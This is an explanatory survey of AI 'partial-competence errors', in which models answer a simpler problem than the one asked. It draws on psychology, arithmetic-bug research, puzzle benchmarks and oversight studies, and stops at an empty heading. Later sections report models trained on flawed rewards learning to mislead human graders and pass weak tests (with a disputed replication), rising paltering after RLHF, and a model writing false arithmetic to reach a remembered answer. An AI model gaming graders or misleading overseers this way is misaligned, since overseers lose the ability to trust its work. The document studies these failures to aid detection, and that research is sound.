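# Detecting AI errors that answer a simpler problem than the one asked

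## What it means to answer a simpler problem

AI models commonly make the mistake of correctly answering a problem that is close to the one they received but easier. For example, a user asks for a proof that a statement holds for every whole number, and the model proves it only for the even ones. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of language models on Dutch word puzzles, contains many milder cases. Each puzzle asks for one answer that fits several clues. Wrong answers from two strong models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, usually fit one or two of the clues but not the rest, as did wrong answers from the best human solver.

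An answer that solves a simpler problem than the one asked is a partial-competence error, meaning it comes from a procedure that is right for some cases or steps of the task and wrong for the rest. The simpler problem is called the substituted problem. These errors deserve separate study because they look like competent work. Much of the reasoning is sound, and a person who checks a few steps or cases may well find nothing wrong.

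Let x be an input to the task, f(x) the right answer, and g(x) the answer that the model's procedure gives. The procedure g is simpler than f, perhaps because it ignores a condition or follows a rule that fits only part of the evidence. On many inputs the two agree, so the model's answer is right even though its procedure is wrong. The error appears only where g(x) differs from f(x). For a proof, the inputs are the cases that the theorem covers. If the theorem is about all whole numbers, a proof that works only for even numbers leaves it unproved for odd numbers.

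If f and g differ on a share ε of inputs, a tester who checks n inputs, each drawn independently at random, misses the error with probability (1 − ε)^n.

### The leap-year example

Counting leap years is a small example. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*, a year in the Gregorian calendar is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. That makes 97 leap years in every 400 years. It is easy to remember only "divisible by 4", which gives 100.

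Here f is the full leap-year rule and g is "divisible by 4". They disagree on 3 years in every 400 (1700, 1800 and 1900, in the cycle that ends with 2000), so ε is 0.75%. If a tester picks 100 years at random from the whole cycle and compares the model's answers with an almanac, the chance of missing the error is 0.9925^100, or about 47%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 400 draws, but a single question about 1900 is enough to expose the error.

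Detection therefore depends heavily on which years the tester tries. A tester who draws only from 1901 to 2099 will never find the error, because the one century year in that range is 2000, and both rules make it a leap year. The tester also needs some idea of what the wrong rule might be, because a question that exposes one faulty rule can miss another. For example, a model that follows "divisible by 4 but not by 100" answers correctly for 1900 and wrongly for 2000.

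### Other causes of the same wrong answer

If a model answers that 1900 was a leap year, it may have used only the "divisible by 4" rule, but there are other possible explanations. For example, it may have made a random slip in applying the full rule, in which case it might get the next century year right.

A model may also invent a fact, which is a different error from answering a simpler problem. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model without internet search derived a claim about a knot from a theorem in a paper that does not exist. The fault there lies in the premises, because an invented theorem can support a proof of exactly the statement the user wanted. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for writing mathematical proofs, therefore separates the two failures. It lists fabricated citations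 under one heading and "problem modification" under another. In problem modification, a model alters the statement, for instance by proving a special case and presenting it as the original theorem.

Deliberate deception also differs from a partial-competence error because it requires the system to give a wrong answer despite having the right one, or at least some internal sign that its answer is wrong.

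The output alone may not show which of these occurred, as with Excel's treatment of the year 1900. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* traces the mistake to Lotus 1-2-3, an early spreadsheet program, where the assumption made leap years easier to handle and harmed almost no date calculations. Microsoft copied the assumption into Excel so that the two programs could share dates, and has knowingly kept it because a correction would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by one day. Excel handles the other century years correctly, including 2100. Excel and the "divisible by 4" rule therefore give the same wrong answer for 1900 for different reasons, and asking about 2100 tells them apart.

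### Roots in psychology and education

*Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2002) calls the human version of this error attribute substitution. A person who finds it hard to judge one attribute of something instead judges a related attribute that comes to mind more readily. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), Kahneman says that people "offer a reasonable answer to a question that they have not been asked."

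His lecture includes a puzzle of Frederick's. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? About half of 93 Princeton students and 56% of 293 students at the University of Michigan got it wrong. The tempting answer is 10 cents. It satisfies the first condition, since a $1 bat and a 10-cent ball do cost $1.10, but it breaks the second, since the bat then costs only 90 cents more. (The ball costs 5 cents.)

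In a stricter experiment, researchers put the suspected easy question and the hard one to separate groups. One group read a sketch of a fictional graduate student, Tom W., and ranked nine fields of study by how closely he resembled a typical student in each. Another group ranked the same fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The researchers had written the sketch so that Tom W. resembled students in the less popular fields, and they gave the second group reasons to distrust it. On statistical grounds, the two rankings should have run in roughly opposite directions, but they nearly coincided, with a correlation of 0.97. The experiment could identify the substituted question because the two questions had different answers in this case.

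Kahneman calls the process silent. Respondents understand the question but don't notice that they are answering a different one, and when they do notice, they correct the answer or drop it. Attribute substitution in people is therefore not deception. Whether anything inside a language model corresponds to noticing is a separate question, so it is safest to compare only the behaviour of people and models.

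Research on children's arithmetic reached a similar conclusion by studying procedures. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, wrote that in their experience pupils follow procedures very well, but often the wrong ones. They rejected the common view among teachers that pupils go wrong because they follow procedures badly. They called a faulty procedure a bug. With one common bug, a pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. For 15,300 − 9,522 the pupil writes 14,222 instead of 5,778. The same pupil gets 589 − 234 right, because no column needs borrowing. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, applied a computer system built on this idea to 1,300 pupils, with a database of 20,000 test items.

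An overseer can badly misjudge such a pupil. Brown and colleagues describe a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. Whenever a column needed a carry, he wrote down the carry digit and forgot the units digit. In one word problem, he correctly set up the sum 2,975 + 1,828 but answered 3,191, which is exactly what his procedure gives. The teacher saw only the final number and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

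The same report describes BUGGY, a computer game in which teachers diagnosed a simulated pupil. One team saw that the pupil gave 13 for 17 + 5, and then tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79. They decided that the pupil was adding the carry to the units digit within each column. That rule fits all three sums, but so does the much cruder rule of adding up every digit in the problem. The team's test problems had been too much like the first example to distinguish the two rules. Their theory failed on the next sum, 21 + 39, where it predicts 51 and the pupil gave 15.

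One objection to explaining errors this way is that somebody can make up a procedure to produce any wrong answer. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, addressed this by accepting a bug only if it generated a pupil's answers on an entire test, digit for digit. They treated slips, where a person does something unintended, separately. Nearly all the systematic errors they found were small variations on the correct procedure. However, Orey and Burton (a different Burton) report in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (1992) that diagnostic programs for subtraction had failed on about half of the children they analysed. Those children may have had no stable procedure, or one that the programs could not represent. Even when a procedure does match the errors, other procedures may match them too, as LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine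 reasoning at scale*, where they modelled the errors of people and AI models as simplified programs.

### Names for the error

AI researchers have not settled on a name for this error. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) uses the term "shortcuts" for what a model takes when it abandons the structure of a sentence. In one example, a bicycle orbits an ambulance. Asked what the bicycle did, the model answers that it "cycled around", which is what bicycles usually do. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) uses "recitation" for repeating the familiar solution to a problem after someone has subtly changed a condition. It tests models on elementary-school problems and altered versions of them, and the leading models of early 2025 often lost more than 60% in accuracy on the altered ones. An and colleagues compare problem modification to specification gaming, in which a system scores well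 on the measure of success without doing the intended task. Other work describes models that misread the question.

Each of the other names suggests a cause, such as laziness, memory, incentives or ambiguity. "Partial-competence error" leaves the cause open, which is an advantage when only the output is available.

A model can also replace the problem asked with a harder one. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models riddles and also questions that have the form of a riddle but contain no trick. The models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and only 50.7% on the plain questions. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in more than a third of the plain questions. A plain question is surely easier than a riddle, so the models replaced an easy problem with a harder but more familiar one. Kahneman's criterion, that the substitute is whatever comes most readily, covers this better than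 difficulty does.

### Overseers and their checks

Whether a partial-competence error does harm depends partly on the overseer, meaning the person, other model or automatic test that judges the model's output. A grader is an overseer that gives an answer a verdict or a score. A false acceptance occurs when a grader marks a wrong answer as correct.

In the leap-year example, a grader that also relies on "divisible by 4" will accept the wrong answer for 1800, 1900 and 2100, so no amount of testing with that grader will reveal the error. Two models, or a model and its grader, have correlated errors when they are wrong on the same items more often than expected by chance.

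A consistency check needs no trusted answer because it compares a model's answers to related questions. In an invariance check, the answer should stay the same after a change that doesn't matter, such as rewording. In a sensitivity check, the answer should change because the tester has changed a condition that matters. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses both kinds of edit to separate memory from reasoning. A model that only recalls an answer should keep it when a small edit alters the question's meaning, and may lose it under a paraphrase. A model that reasons should change its answer when the meaning changes and keep it under a paraphrase. The two checks catch different errors. For example, a model that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year will answer yes to both "Was 1900 a leap year?" and "Did February 1900 have 29 days?", so the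 invariance check finds nothing. Changing 1900 to 2000 should change the answer from no to yes, but the model answers yes both times, so the sensitivity check exposes the faulty rule.

A verifier is a model or program that decides whether a solution is correct. Aletheia, the mathematics research agent that Feng and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, has a verifier that examines each solution separately from the part of the system that wrote it. But a verifier can confirm that a proof is valid even when the proof answers a question nobody meant to ask. Statement fidelity means that the statement a model proved or solved is the intended one. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50 technically valid answers to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős missed the intended problem.

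Detecting these errors becomes harder as the work becomes harder to judge. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that the overseer cannot reliably judge unaided. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. An overseer can check leap years in an almanac, but there may be nothing to look up for a long proof or a large program. The overseer then has to rely on signs of quality that fall short of a full check, and a correct solution to a simpler problem shows most of those signs.

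## Evidence that models use simplified rules

The most detailed evidence that AI models apply simplified rules comes from a November 2026 study by LeGris and colleagues. They collected thousands of wrong answers that people and AI models gave to visual puzzles, then searched for rules that would have produced those answers. In effect, they automated what Brown and Burton did with children's arithmetic.

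### Recovering a rule from a wrong answer

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each one shows pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, building the answer cell by cell. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common shape, which turns red.

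A solver can fill a grid in many ways, so a wrong answer reveals a good deal about the rule the solver used. People's most common wrong answer to the blue-and-red puzzle matches a rule that turns the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but fails on the third.

LeGris and colleagues started from a correct program for each puzzle, written in a small programming language that another researcher had designed for ARC. They gave one of Google's Gemini models the puzzle, the correct program and one wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that wrong answer. Gemini made 15 attempts per wrong answer, five each with a limit of two, four and eight changed lines. The researchers ran every edited program and kept only those that reproduced the wrong answer, allowing up to two cells to differ on all but the smallest grids.

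The method is biased towards short programs. Each edit replaces one line, and the researchers' software deletes any earlier lines whose results the new line no longer uses, so an edited program can shrink but can't grow. To measure this bias, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure with the correct answer in place of the wrong one. Any shortening in these control programs comes from the method. On the puzzles with hand-written programs, the controls were 5.2% shorter than the originals, while the programs that matched people's errors were 19.1% shorter. The difference of 13.9 percentage points is the simplification associated with the errors.

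Some simplifications are drastic. One puzzle requires the solver to try all eight rotations and reflections of a small pattern and choose the one that fits the surrounding cells. Two of the most common wrong answers match programs that always apply the same flip or the same rotation, omitting fourteen lines of the correct program.

### What happens as models improve

The study tested two models whose weights anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. It ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Each configuration answered each of 400 puzzles ten times.

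| Model and effort | Answers correct | Wrong answers matched by an edited program | Shortening beyond the controls | Matched errors that used the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9 points | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6 points | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3 points | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3 points | 42.6% |

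The last two columns cover only the 56 puzzles on which people and all four configurations made errors that the method could match. A stronger model fails mostly on harder puzzles, so without this restriction the comparison would mix the effect of the model with the effect of puzzle difficulty.

Weaker configurations simplified more. Across the four model configurations and people, accuracy and shortening had a correlation of −0.80, but this is based on only five data points, three of which are the same model at different settings. The correlation for the four model configurations alone is about −0.97, so people seem to fit the trend less well. The results for GPT-OSS-120B alone are better evidence because only its reasoning effort changed. When that was raised from low to high, the extra shortening fell from 29.3 points to 18.6.

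LeGris and colleagues also ran each recovered program on the puzzle's own examples. For GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, 20.2% of the matched errors came from rules that fit some of the examples but not all, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3.5-27B. Another 3.0% and 6.7%, respectively, came from rules that fit every example but still gave the wrong final answer. Those are hard to call mistakes, since the examples did not exclude them. But even for Qwen3.5-27B, more than half of the matched errors came from rules that fit none of the examples, so a quick check against the examples would have exposed them.

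The most common error was performing the right operation based on the wrong feature, as in the example of the rightmost shape. LeGris and colleagues call this attribute misselection and model it on Kahneman and Frederick's attribute substitution. Attribute misselection made up 43% of matched errors for the weakest configuration and 64% for the strongest. Counting all the puzzles, errors that fit no category fell from 33.4% to 9.6%. Partial programs, in which the solver carries out some steps correctly and omits the rest, were much less common, at roughly a tenth of errors for GPT-OSS-120B.

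Stronger models therefore simplify less, and the errors they still make are more systematic. The claim about systematic errors applies only to errors that the method could match, and the matched share falls as models improve. Qwen3.5-27B gave 806 wrong answers. After the researchers removed unusable grids, near misses and plain copies of a grid in the puzzle, 575 remained. The method matched 296 of these, or 37% of all the wrong answers. The rest may follow no rule, or may follow rules too far from the correct program for the method to match. Some may come from rules more complicated than the correct one, which the method will tend to miss because it cannot add lines to the program.

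A recovered program also shows only that a rule could have produced an answer, not that the model used it. The researchers did not examine the models' written reasoning. When they tested the search on 148 errors they had planted, it found a matching program for 147 of them, but it found the exact planted program only about two-thirds of the time. It assigned the right category in at most 76% of cases. The percentages for each kind of error are therefore approximate.

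Another limit is the choice of models and puzzles. The most capable models now solve nearly all of the ARC puzzles in this set, which leaves few errors to study. *The Shared Word*, the test on Dutch word puzzles, helps because it includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model from July 2026 that solved 88.8% of the puzzles. Of Sol's 18 wrong answers in one run, not counting blanks and answers that turned out to be acceptable, 13 fit two of the three clues. A small Dutch model, Fietje 2 Instruct, gave 187 wrong answers, of which only 35 fit two clues. Many of the others just repeated words from a clue. Eighteen errors are not many, but they show the same pattern on a very different task, with the stronger model's wrong answers fitting more of the evidence.

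### Altering a familiar problem

A researcher can predict an error instead of working backwards from one. If a model has learned a procedure for a well-known problem, the researcher can expect it to give the old answer when a small change makes the procedure inapplicable. The Tom W. experiment used the same logic, because it relied on two questions with different answers.

RoR-Bench, the benchmark from *Recitation over Reasoning*, contains 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese. One original problem asks when two cars will meet if they leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. The answer is 300/130 hours, or about 2.3. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. In April 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1% on the originals and 29.9% on the altered problems, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5% and 22.7%.

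Models may reasonably treat the altered wording as a typo and answer the likely intended question, but this explains only a small part of the failure. When the researchers told the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording, the average gap between original and altered problems shrank only from 52 points to 47. On the altered problems, o1 rose to 41.0% but DeepSeek-R1 only to 26.3%. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. The researchers found that models often became too strict about wording, for instance refusing to judge whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness.

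In harder mathematics, it is difficult to change the method a problem requires without also making the problem harder. MATH-Perturb (2025) alters the hardest problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions, with "simple" changes that leave the original solution method usable and "hard" changes that make it fail, according to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025). A model that depends on a remembered method should cope with the simple changes but not the hard ones. However, the hard changes also make the problems somewhat more complex, which could itself explain a lower score. The same doubt applies more strongly to *RIDE* (2025), which rewrites contest problems to make them harder. It reports an average relative drop of 21.7% across models, with a decline even for GPT-5, but harder problems would be expected to lower scores anyway.

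Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, avoid this confusion by changing only the numbers in a problem. In their Alice in Wonderland problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 was almost always right with one choice of N and M and almost always wrong with another. Averaged over four choices, GPT-4o scored 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%. Yet models that failed on this problem reliably gave the correct total number of girls, which requires the same sum.

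Models from late 2024 and early 2025 that reason before answering did better on average, though not always reliably. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% and o1-mini 53%. Across this version and two harder ones, o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70%. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 0.3% on the friends version, although it scored 94% on a standard set of much harder mathematics problems.

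These swings in GPT-4's accuracy are weaker evidence of a simplified rule than they first appear, because a model that always forgot to count Alice would be wrong for every choice of numbers. They suggest an unstable procedure rather than one fixed faulty rule. But Nezhurina and colleagues also deliberately produced a partly correct procedure by training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the Alice problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most choices of numbers, but it still did badly on a close variant that mentions both Alice and her brother Bob.

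Other edits leave a problem with no sensible answer. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 1,000 of these for *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*. In one original problem, a man earns $6,000, spends two-thirds on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives $700 to his daughter, which leaves $800. In the edited version, he donates three-quarters of the rest, so he has only $500 left and can't give his daughter $700. A model that answers −$200 has done the arithmetic correctly but has treated the story as if it made sense.

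Ma and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, giving full marks for identifying the flaw in a problem and half marks for partly identifying it. GPT-4o solved 86% of the original problems and scored 61% on spotting the flaws. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model that specialises in mathematics, solved 89% of the originals but scored only 27% on spotting the flaws. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3 did much better at spotting them, scoring 82% and 89%. Skill at solving problems is evidently separate from skill at noticing flawed ones.

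DeepSeek-R1's 82% is hard to reconcile with its result on RoR-Bench, where it recognised fewer than 10% of the unsolvable problems. A likely reason is that many of the flaws in Ma and colleagues' problems produce an impossible number during the calculation. RoR-Bench's unsolvable problems look like classic puzzles with one condition changed so that they can't be solved, such as finding the odd ball with an inaccurate balance. A model can follow the usual method for these puzzles to the end without seeing any sign of the flaw.

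### Results for 2026 models

A model that gets an altered problem wrong may have answered the original problem, or it may have made some other error. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses mathematics problems so that they ask for a different quantity, then counts how often a model still gives the original answer. It calls this answer anchoring, and finds more of it on older, widely copied problem sets than on newer ones such as the 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest, as one would expect if models have memorized the older answers.

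In one of its examples, the original answer was 20 and the correct new answer was −1. The model first calculated −1, then stated that a number of feet cannot be negative and wrote that 100 − |−1| = 20, although the left side equals 99. No simplified rule for the new problem gives 20, so the model evidently reused the old answer and wrote false arithmetic to reach it.

*The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026) gives further evidence about memory, from models that include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday (his horse is called Sunday). In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. To find out which riddles the models had memorised, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each one and asked for the rest. The better a model knew a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the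 original (the odds rose by 43%) and the less likely it was to answer the altered version correctly (the odds fell by 24%). This is strong evidence of substitution, because a general weakness at riddles would move both odds in the same direction.

However, all nine models answered without extended reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B simplified less when it reasoned more, so the models might well do better on the altered riddles with extended reasoning.

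*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used default reasoning settings in its main test, and its results are more favourable to the models. The study began with a question that spread on social media in February 2026: should someone who wants to wash a car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? All four chat assistants in the original post advised walking, which leaves the car at home. They apparently answered the simpler question of how to travel a short distance.

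Li and colleagues first examined seven downloadable models by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For each distance d they measured a score,

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each answer. A positive score favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance really is what matters. If a model fully took account of the need to bring the car, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. In all seven models the car-wash curve instead had nearly the same shape as the coffee-shop curve, shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount:

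s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ, with δ negative.

The models took the car into account, but only as one factor to weigh against the short distance. Six of the seven favoured walking at short range and switched to driving at between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but its curve had the same shape as the others. It got the answer right only because it had little preference for walking to begin with, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

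A correct answer can therefore come from the same simplified procedure as a wrong one. To separate the two, Li and colleagues wrote 100 everyday scenarios in two versions that differ by a few words at most. In one version an unstated condition rules out the tempting choice, and in the other it does not apply. For instance, changing a couch to a lamp changes whether a person can carry it. Let p_A be how often a model takes the precaution when the condition applies, and p_R how often it takes the precaution when the condition is absent. The study's measure is

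S = p_A − p_R.

A model that always takes the precaution gets p_A = 1, which looks perfect, but S = 0. Claude Opus 4.6 had p_A = 1.00 and p_R = 0.18, so S was 0.82. GPT-5.4 had 0.92 and 0.31, which gives 0.61. The best result was 0.88, from DeepSeek V4 Pro, slightly above the 0.87 of the human raters. (The human figure is probably too high, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the raters agreed.)

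By this measure, the strongest models of early 2026 rarely overlooked a condition that applied, and more often acted on one that didn't. The car-wash type, where some object has to be at the destination, remained an exception. In a broader set of questions from the same study, models averaged 61.5% on that type (GPT-5.4 scored 60.6%) and between 82% and 93% on the other types.

Models did better on the 2026 tests than their collapse on RoR-Bench in 2025 would suggest, but the tests differ too much to measure progress. On the newer tests, some models still rely on the familiar version of a question when a small edit has changed the right answer.

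### Whether the errors resemble human ones

LeGris and colleagues recovered programs for both humans and AI models, which let them test the common claim that AI systems make mistakes no human would make. Human errors had the same general features as the models' errors. They also came from shorter programs, and about a fifth came from rules that fit only some of the examples. The most common fault was using the wrong feature, which accounted for 45% of matched errors.

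The researchers then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors by the operations that each recovered program added or removed. Given one human error and one model error on the same puzzle, the classifiers correctly identified the model's error in 74% to 77% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. For the two strongest configurations, they did so in only 57% to 63% of cases, which was not reliably better than guessing. The difference may be partly due to the amount of data, since the classifiers had 991 errors to learn from for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort and 197 for Qwen3.5-27B. The comparison also ignores everything about an error except the added or removed operations. Even so, the results don't support the idea that stronger models make stranger mistakes.

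People and models did differ in which puzzles they got wrong most often. People's success rates correlated with those of each model configuration at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the configurations correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. The upper end of that second range is probably due in part to three of the four configurations being the same model. An overseer who knows the usual human mistakes may therefore recognise a model's error when they see it, but will be poor at predicting which problems the model gets wrong.

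The Dutch word puzzles show a milder version of the same result. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95% of the puzzles that all three human solvers got right and 72.5% of those that none of them got right, so human difficulty only partly predicted where Sol would fail.

People and models made opposite mistakes on riddles. The 100 people in *The Riddle Riddle* solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones, while the models did far better on the real riddles. Looking for a trick that wasn't there caused 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles, while reading the question too literally caused 58% of people's errors on real ones. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, but the models had probably seen most of the riddles in training. This difference in familiarity may explain some of the contrast.

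People may also be more willing to leave a question unanswered. Of the 79 Dutch puzzles that the best human solver didn't get right at first marking, the solver left 47 blank, having thought of nothing good enough to write down. Sol left 7 of 28 blank, because it reached its reasoning limit before it had an answer. An overseer can tell from a blank that something went wrong, but not from an answer that fits two of three clues.

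## How training can favour errors that graders miss

When developers use a grader's verdicts to train a model, a false acceptance also affects the model's later answers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the model to give high-scoring kinds of answer more often. A wrong answer that the grader accepts gets the same reward as a correct one, so training reinforces the faulty procedure that produced it.

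### What an imperfect grader selects

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 90 with obvious errors and 10 with subtle ones. The grader catches 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. A second, independent check has the same catch rates.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total | Subtle share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before grading | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| After one check | 9 | 8 | 17 | 47% |
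| After two checks | 0.9 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 88% |

Filtering is clearly worthwhile, because two checks cut the total number of errors from 100 to about 7 and reduce even the subtle ones. But each check catches a smaller share of the errors it receives than the one before. The first catches 83%, the second 57%, and a third would catch only 29%. If the second grader has the same blind spots as the first, it will catch none of the eight subtle errors that reach it.

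Filtering only removes answers, whereas training changes which answers the model gives next. In a simple model of training, each round changes the share of every kind of answer according to how often the grader accepts it:

p′ = p · a / ā

Here p is the share of one kind of answer before the round, p′ is its share afterwards, a is the fraction of those answers that the grader accepts, and ā is the average acceptance rate over all answers. Any kind of answer that the grader accepts more often than average becomes more common, whether or not it is right.

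If we now add 100 correct answers to the 100 wrong ones, and the grader accepts every correct answer, it accepts 117 of the 200 answers, so ā is 58.5%. After one round of training, obvious errors fall from 45% of the model's answers to 7.7%, but subtle errors rise from 5% to 6.8%. In the next round ā is 91.7%, above the 80% acceptance rate for subtle errors, so their share starts to fall and correct answers eventually replace them.

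That outcome requires a model that can give correct answers. If it can't, subtle errors rise from 10% of its output to 47% and then 88%, as in the table. The outcome also requires a grader that prefers correct answers. If the grader accepted only 70% of them, perhaps because careful answers are longer and harder to follow, subtle errors would grow relative to correct answers in every round.

In real training, a model does not necessarily learn all of its grader's mistakes. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, note that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so a model may ignore scattered grading mistakes that follow no pattern. They expect systematic mistakes to be more persistent, because a simple rule that exploits them earns a lot of reward. Many partial-competence errors follow simple rules of this kind, since LeGris and colleagues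 could reproduce them with programs simpler than the correct one.

### An experiment with human graders

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their ratings, and developers then train the first model to score well with the reward model.

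One task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models. The "task-specific" one imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the "general" one imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of two models. The other task was to write programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. The models that did the two tasks were small, with 7 billion parameters each.

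The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers about the passages and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but the judges assessed it less accurately in the outputs from after the training.

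| Setting | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. The rates for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they measure how convincing its mistakes were.

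The programming task comes closest to partial-competence errors. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, they found that people judged programs mostly by writing simple tests, about 2.4 per program, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. A program that handled only simple inputs could therefore earn the full reward. The model learned to pass those two tests, but its wrong programs could also pass all of the three to five tests that a judge had written, even though training had used none of those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote.

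The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and a more complicated structure. This made them harder to read, so judges had to rely more on their tests. Judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540), so carelessness does not explain their mistakes.

As a control, the researchers trained models with rewards only for right answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and false acceptances rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

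### The failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The training software cut each passage off so early that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. When they reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

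They then repeated the experiment with the general reward, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. They also saw no sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage accounts for most of the improvement.

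The replication covered one of the three settings and did not include human judges. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that text was cut off in the programming task too, where about 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit. A limit on the length of the model's output may also have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But in *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, the LessWrong forum version of their critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

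In the forum version, the original researchers reply and stand by their claim. They argue that cutting off long inputs is common outside the largest companies, and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. The second argument is somewhat convincing, since people often judge summaries of documents they haven't read. However, the 2024 paper mentioned neither choice and presented its set-up as standard practice.

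The simple model of training explains both results. Without the passage, the model could be right only by luck, so it could raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively. Training favoured correct answers when the model had the passage and could work them out. The reading results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but they illustrate what can happen when the model can't do a task and the grader can't check the answer. The programming result is better evidence that rewarding success on easy cases produces errors that people miss.

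*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related effect with different measures, comparing a model before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a test based on an online marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and "paltering" (misleading someone with true statements).

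### Rewarding only the final answer

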